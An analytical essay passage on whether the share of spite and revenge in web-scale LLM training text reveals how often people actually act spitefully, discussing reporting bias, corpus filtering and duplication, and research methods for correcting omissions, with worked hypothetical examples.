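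Even a perfect classifier of this kind would not count spite. A rant against an ethnic group is toxic even if it describes nobody harming anyone. A court report about a man who poisoned his neighbour's dog promotes nothing, so it would be topical at most, and a complaint about not being invited to lunch would probably count as safe. Toxicity and spite do overlap. One snippet that Mendu and colleagues' model labelled toxic advises the reader to send a man a photo of a fake positive pregnancy test, copy in his girlfriend and wait for the results. But the snippet only suggests this, and nobody knows whether any reader did it.

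Conflict is closer to spite than toxicity is, but it is much broader. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, rated about 13 million short passages from an earlier version of Dolma on features of storytelling, including how central conflict was to the passage. Their definition of conflict includes struggles with oneself, with an institution and with the physical environment, so a passage about a climber in a storm could score as high as one about two brothers fighting over a will.

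Counting spite would require new labels based on what the people in each passage wanted, and labellers would often disagree. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), two students decided whether they would remove each of 500 sentences from a training corpus. They disagreed on 15% of the sentences, although many were deliberately difficult cases. If only a few per cent of passages described spite, that much disagreement could change the count severalfold.

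The unit of counting matters too, because the share of pages that mention spite, the share of passages that do and the share of described acts that are spiteful could all be very different. Mendu and colleagues counted pages, so a page with one insult counted as much as a page with fifty. Johnson and colleagues used three-sentence passages, and only 35% of the passages in one of their samples contained two or more events.

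### Between an act and a training corpus

Even if researchers agreed on labels and counted every passage about spite, their count would differ from the number of spiteful acts for several reasons.

Many acts never get written about, especially quiet ones such as cutting off a friend. People also write about acts that never happened, in novels, jokes, threats and false accusations. Software can remove some of these. The program that Johnson and colleagues used to find events ignores hypothetical, negated and future ones, so it should skip "I could have killed him". But their definition of an event doesn't distinguish a murder in a novel from one in a newspaper.

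Repetition also increases the number of mentions. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), over half of the documents in some well-known training collections have at least one duplicate. Gordon and Van Durme suggest counting only distinct mentions, because text such as song lyrics appears on many websites. Developers can easily delete exact copies, but it is much harder for them to recognise that forty different articles about a trial describe the same crime.

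A few prolific writers can also inflate the number of mentions. Suppose 99 people each write once in a year about an act of revenge, and another person writes every day about a former husband's revenge. That person produces 365 of the 464 mentions, or 79%, and all 365 may concern the same act.

The mix of genres also affects the count. The same 2026 review describes C4 as leaning heavily towards Wikipedia, patents and American news, including the *New York Times*. Patents are unlikely to mention revenge, while the *Times* publishes a great deal about homicide. Johnson and colleagues found that the amount of storytelling varies across sources, topics and formats, and also within individual sources. Knowing that a corpus is 10% forum posts is therefore not enough to estimate how many stories about wrongs it contains.

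Developers then choose which pages to keep, which can change how common hate and violence are in a corpus without any change in people's behaviour. Pages that discuss hate and violence are almost three times as common in FineWeb as in Common Crawl, partly because FineWeb's quality filters remove shopping pages and news makes up more of what is left.

Filters meant to remove harmful text can remove the wrong things. Stranisci and colleagues tested four of them on web sentences that mention gender or regional origin, and found that their decisions often depended on particular words rather than meaning. Student reviewers would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that a filter had flagged. Another 2,948 sentences passed all four filters even though a separate model classed them as toxic or as harmful portrayals of a group. The sample is too specialised to give a general error rate, but a filter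 of this kind could easily delete a victim's account because it quotes an insult, and keep a politely worded plan for revenge.

Developers also repeat and rewrite text. The makers of Dolma 3 included two to seven copies of each document that they rated highly. Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful pages to explain what was wrong with them. The model turned a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child. A corpus that includes both versions mentions the lynchings more often, although no person chose to write about them again.

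### An equation with more unknowns

The equation from the beginning, mentions = events × reporting rate, treated invented events as a higher reporting rate for real ones. Separating the two, and allowing for genres and for developers' decisions, gives

mentions in the corpus = the sum, over all genres, of copies × (events × reporting rate + invented mentions)

Here the reporting rate is the number of mentions in that genre per real event, and invented mentions are mentions of events that never happened. "Copies" is the average number of times a mention from that genre appears in the corpus. It is below 1 if the developer removes more mentions than they add by repeating others.

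Suppose the people of a region commit 1,000 acts of revenge, and a developer triples the news in a training corpus, keeps the novels as they are and removes half of the forum posts.

| Genre | Reporting rate | Invented mentions | Mentions written | Copies | Mentions in the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.05 | 0 | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Novels | 0 | 200 | 200 | 1 | 200 |
| Forums | 0.10 | 20 | 120 | 0.5 | 60 |
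| Total | | | 370 | | 410 |

Someone who knew all the other numbers could calculate the number of real acts. The corpus contains 210 invented mentions, 200 from novels and 10 from forums, and the remaining 200 mentions describe real acts. Each real act produces an average of 3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.2 mentions, so there were 200 ÷ 0.2 = 1,000 real acts.

However, the estimate is very sensitive to mistakes. If the researcher thought the novels contained 300 invented acts instead of 200, only 100 mentions would be left for real acts, and the estimate would fall to 500. With a real corpus, the developer may know the number of copies, but nobody knows the reporting rates for revenge, and sorting true stories from invented ones on a forum is largely guesswork.

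### If 5% of passages describe revenge

To see how much the reporting rate alone matters, suppose that every mention is true and the corpus contains no copies. A researcher collects passages about how people responded to a wrong and finds that, say, 5% describe revenge. In the rest, people complained, forgave, forgot or did something else.

The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the share that is revenge divided by the share that isn't. The odds in the text are 5 ÷ 95 = 0.0526. The real odds are then

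real odds = odds in the text ÷ (reporting rate of revenge ÷ reporting rate of other responses)

and dividing the real odds by one plus the real odds turns them back into a share. If people report revenge half as readily as other responses, for instance, the real odds are 0.0526 ÷ 0.5 = 0.105, and the real share is 0.105 ÷ 1.105 = 9.5%.

| How readily people report revenge, compared with other responses | Real odds | Real share of responses that are revenge |
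|---|---|---|
| Half as readily | 0.105 | 9.5% |
| Equally readily | 0.0526 | 5% |
| 43 times as readily | 0.00122 | 0.12% |
| 18,000 times as readily | 0.0000029 | 0.0003% |

The same 5% could therefore mean that people avenge nearly one wrong in ten or about three in a million. The two large ratios come from other subjects, with 43 being the over-representation of homicide in the *New York Times* and 18,000 the crude gap between plane crashes and car crashes in web text. Nobody has measured the ratio for revenge. A ratio of one half is possible because much revenge is quiet and people are reluctant to admit to it.

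More text would not narrow the range, because the sampling error in the 5% figure is only about 0.4 percentage points either way for a random sample of 10,000 passages.

The Dutch survey provides a check from outside the text. It implied at least five acts of revenge per 1,000 people per year. If people avenged only three wrongs in a million, each person would have to suffer about 1,700 wrongs a year, or nearly five a day, to match that rate. That is hard to believe unless a wrong can be as small as a slow reply to a message. A ratio of 43 would require only about four wrongs a year, which is plausible. The survey is therefore good evidence against the lowest estimate, but it doesn't show which of the others is closest.

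### Disappointed expectations

Gordon and Van Durme saw "no silver bullet" for reporting bias, but they looked for indirect clues, such as complaints about sore legs. Another clue is a sentence like "The tree had no branches", which suggests that trees normally have them. Someone who uses the phrase "the man I met yesterday" to identify somebody also reveals that people meet men, although the sentence is about something else. Identifying phrases like this are also biased, since people write about a "plane that crashed" more often than a "plane that landed".

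*Using Textual Patterns to Learn Expected Event Frequencies* (Gordon and Schubert, 2012) estimates how often people do things from the way they write about them. A person who writes "I hadn't slept in days" presumably expects people to sleep at least daily, and hardly anyone complains of not having slept for two hours. Gordon and Schubert searched newspapers, novels, blogs and Wikipedia for such complaints, for reports of the last or next time somebody did something, and for phrases such as "every week".

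Their program used these phrases to assign each activity a frequency, from several times a day to a few times a decade. It allowed for some exaggeration. If people wrote both that they hadn't slept for days and that they hadn't slept for years, it used days.

Two judges rated 200 of the results, such as the claim that people who regularly drive taxis do so daily or several times a week. On a scale from 1 (agree) to 5 (disagree), their average ratings were 2.45 and 2.46, between leaning towards agreement and unsure. Answering "daily" for every activity scored worse, at 3.06 and 3.51, so the phrases contain some information about frequency. But the judges judged only whether a claim sounded reasonable, and nobody compared the claims with measured behaviour.

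The method would not work for spite without changes. It covers things people do fairly regularly, and Gordon and Schubert excluded activities that depend on some occasion arising, such as overcoming adversity. This would rule out revenge, which depends on being wronged first. They also removed passive statements such as "a person may be attacked", but victims often use the passive to describe what happened to them. The estimates apply only to people who do the activity at all, so they could not show what share of people ever take revenge.

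A modified search might look for sentences such as "He humiliated her, and she didn't even try to get back at him". If these were much more common after some wrongs than after others, they could show which wrongs writers expect people to avenge. But writers may be wrong about how common revenge is. In the Montpellier experiment, participants expected more than twice as many people to destroy money as actually did. An error that size would be small compared with the gaps in the table above, but one laboratory game is weak evidence that people's errors about revenge are usually that small. A writer may also mention that someone didn't retaliate in order to praise them, without thinking that most people would have retaliated.

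Gordon and Van Durme also suggest combining text with online workers' ratings of how common each activity is. The workers could rely on their own lives to rate sleeping or eating lunch, but for spite they would have the same difficulty as the participants in Montpellier.

### Filling in what writers leave out

Another method uses Grice's principles in reverse. It assumes that writers omit what readers can infer, so it treats an omission as a clue. *Inverting Grice's Maxims to Learn Rules from Natural Language Extractions* (Sorower, Dietterich and colleagues, 2011) describes a program that learns rules about the world together with rules about how people write. For example, it can learn that if one football team lost, the other won, and that an article which names the loser needn't name the winner. Writers also add a fact when leaving it out would mislead, as when they call someone an "Egyptian-born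 Canadian" so that readers don't assume he is an Egyptian citizen.

Each rule has a weight, and the program gives a higher probability to accounts of the world that satisfy more of the heavily weighted rules. It starts with the facts that articles mention, uses its rules to guess the missing ones, and adjusts the weights to fit. It repeats the guessing and adjusting until the weights stop changing much.

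The researchers trained the method on news articles about 56 American football games and tested it on 55 others. It correctly filled in the missing details for every game where they could be worked out from the articles with the right rules. A standard method, which assumed that omissions were random, did so for half of those games.

Their 41 articles about ships hijacked by Somali pirates are closer to the problem of estimating a rate. Sixteen of the articles gave both the country that owned the ship and the country whose flag it flew, and the two countries were different in 14 of those, or 88%. Journalists have more reason to give both countries when they differ, so 88% is probably too high an estimate of how many of the ships flew a foreign flag. If the ships in the other 25 articles all flew their owners' flags, as the program inferred, the figure was 14 out of 41, or 34%. That inference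 could be wrong, since some journalists may have thought readers wouldn't care about a foreign flag and left it out.

The program also had trouble when articles left out a lot. In one test with artificial data, it received only 42% of the facts and no complete description of any game. It still reconstructed 41% of the games, but it also learned the rule that the home team always wins.

This approach could help recover spiteful motives that writers leave unstated. A writer who reports that a woman scratched her former boyfriend's car the day after he left her may not call it revenge, because readers can see that it was. A program with good rules about motives could add the missing label.

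Sorower and colleagues' method is much less suited to recovering missing acts. If an article names the loser of a football game, there must have been a winner, but the victim of an insult may not have responded. Under Grice's principles, an article that doesn't mention a response implies that the victim did what readers would expect, but the victim may have taken revenge and hidden it. The method also treats what articles mention as true, which is reasonable for football results but not for novels or for one neighbour's claims about another. Finally, no rule about omissions can find a quarrel that nobody has written about.

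### What is in a picture and what people mention

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, tried to separate what a photograph shows from what people say about it. They trained a program on about 80,000 photographs with captions. One part of it estimated whether something was in the picture, and another estimated whether a person would mention it. Leaving aside mentions of things that aren't there, which the program also allowed for, the calculation is

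chance of a mention = chance that it is there × chance that people mention it if it is there

The captions show only how often people mention something. If it comes up in 5% of captions, it could be in 10% of pictures and mentioned half the time, or in 50% of pictures and mentioned a tenth of the time. The program can do better because it has the pictures as well as the captions. If it has learned what yellow looks like from captioned yellow cars, it can recognise the colour in a photograph of bananas whose caption leaves it out.

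To check the results, the researchers used photographs in which people had labelled every object of certain kinds, whether or not the captions mentioned it. The object that captions neglected most appeared about twice as often as people mentioned it. The researchers also scored programs out of 100 on how well they ranked pictures containing an object above pictures without it. A standard program scored 63.7, theirs scored 66.8, and one trained on the complete labels scored 76.3, so their method closed about a quarter of the gap.

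On Flickr photographs, it nearly doubled the standard program's score, from 5.7 to 11.2. But this test used tags that people had chosen to add, so it measured how well the program predicted what people would mention rather than how well it recognised what was in the photographs.

The part of the program that judged what people would mention also needed the picture. Without it, that part raised the score for predicting words in captions only from 34.0 to 34.3, compared with 36.3 when it could use the picture.

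An account of a quarrel comes with no picture of it, so a researcher would need some other record of what happened. Gordon and Van Durme suggest using video to learn about mundane acts that nobody writes down, such as blinking. A company's complete email records might reveal who left whom off an invitation, including the cases nobody complained about. A researcher could compare these omissions with the complaints that people posted. But the emails would not show whether someone left a colleague out from spite or by mistake. Misra and colleagues could test their program because people can look at a photograph and agree that it contains a bicycle, but nobody has a set of office emails labelled with the true motives.

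### Reporting rates from events with known counts

The most direct way to correct for reporting bias is to measure the reporting rate where someone has counted the events, then apply that rate elsewhere. Death registers make this possible for homicide. It might also work for revenge killings in a city where detectives record the motive for each killing. A researcher could match those cases to newspaper articles, calculate the average number of articles per revenge killing, and use that rate to estimate the number of revenge killings in a nearby city with similar newspapers but poor police records.

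Even then, a reporting rate from one source may not apply to another. The ratio of the reporting rate for homicide to that for heart disease differed about fourfold between studies of American news, so applying one study's ratio to the newspapers in another could produce an error of that size.

Applying a rate for killings to petty spite would be far riskier, because petty spite is much less newsworthy. A researcher could use assaults and thefts as intermediate cases to try to estimate how the reporting rate falls as the harm gets smaller, but could not check whether the trend extends to petty spite, which has no reliable count. Reporting also does not simply rise with the seriousness of the harm, since victims report only a low share of rapes to the police.

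A survey could measure the reporting rate for spite itself. Researchers could ask people every evening whether they had done or suffered anything spiteful, and whether they had written about it publicly. Suppose that participants described 200 acts and that four of these led to one public post each. The estimated reporting rate would be 4 ÷ 200 = 0.02. Because only four acts led to posts, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.005 and 0.05. This tenfold range is still much narrower than the one in the table.

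This is the most promising of the four methods for spite because it measures the reporting rate instead of inferring it from what the text leaves out. However, it depends on people admitting to spite, and those who hide it from a researcher are probably also less likely to write about it in public. The measured reporting rate would then be too high for spite in general. Such a survey also directly estimates how often people are spiteful, so researchers no longer need the corpus for that population. The reporting rate would be useful mainly for places or periods that have text but no survey, if people there write about spite in roughly the same way.

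### From behaviour back to text

The same difficulty arises in estimating the odds of revenge in the text from the real odds. Suppose researchers knew that people respond to 10% of wrongs with revenge. The real odds would be 10 ÷ 90 = 0.111, and multiplying them by the ratio of reporting rates would give the odds in the text.

| How readily people report revenge, compared with other responses | Odds in the text | Share of passages that describe revenge |
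|---|---|---|
| Half as readily | 0.056 | 5.3% |
| Equally readily | 0.111 | 10% |
| 43 times as readily | 4.8 | 83% |
| 18,000 times as readily | 2,000 | 99.95% |

A known rate of behaviour is therefore compatible with almost any share of text. Fiction weakens the connection further. If nobody in a country ever took revenge, the first part of the longer equation would be zero, but its novelists could still write many novels about revenge, and those novels would go into the corpus.

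Changes in behaviour may not show up in the text either. If acts of revenge fell by half while newspapers mentioned each one twice as often, the number of mentions would stay the same.

Researchers can instead measure the share of spiteful text by having people label a random sample of passages. The sample has to be large because most web text is about other things. If 1% of passages are about how someone responded to a wrong, and 5% of those describe revenge, then one passage in 2,000 describes revenge, and a sample of 10,000 would contain about five. A classifier could search much more text, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of the other passages, it would produce about 20 false positives for every passage that does describe revenge.
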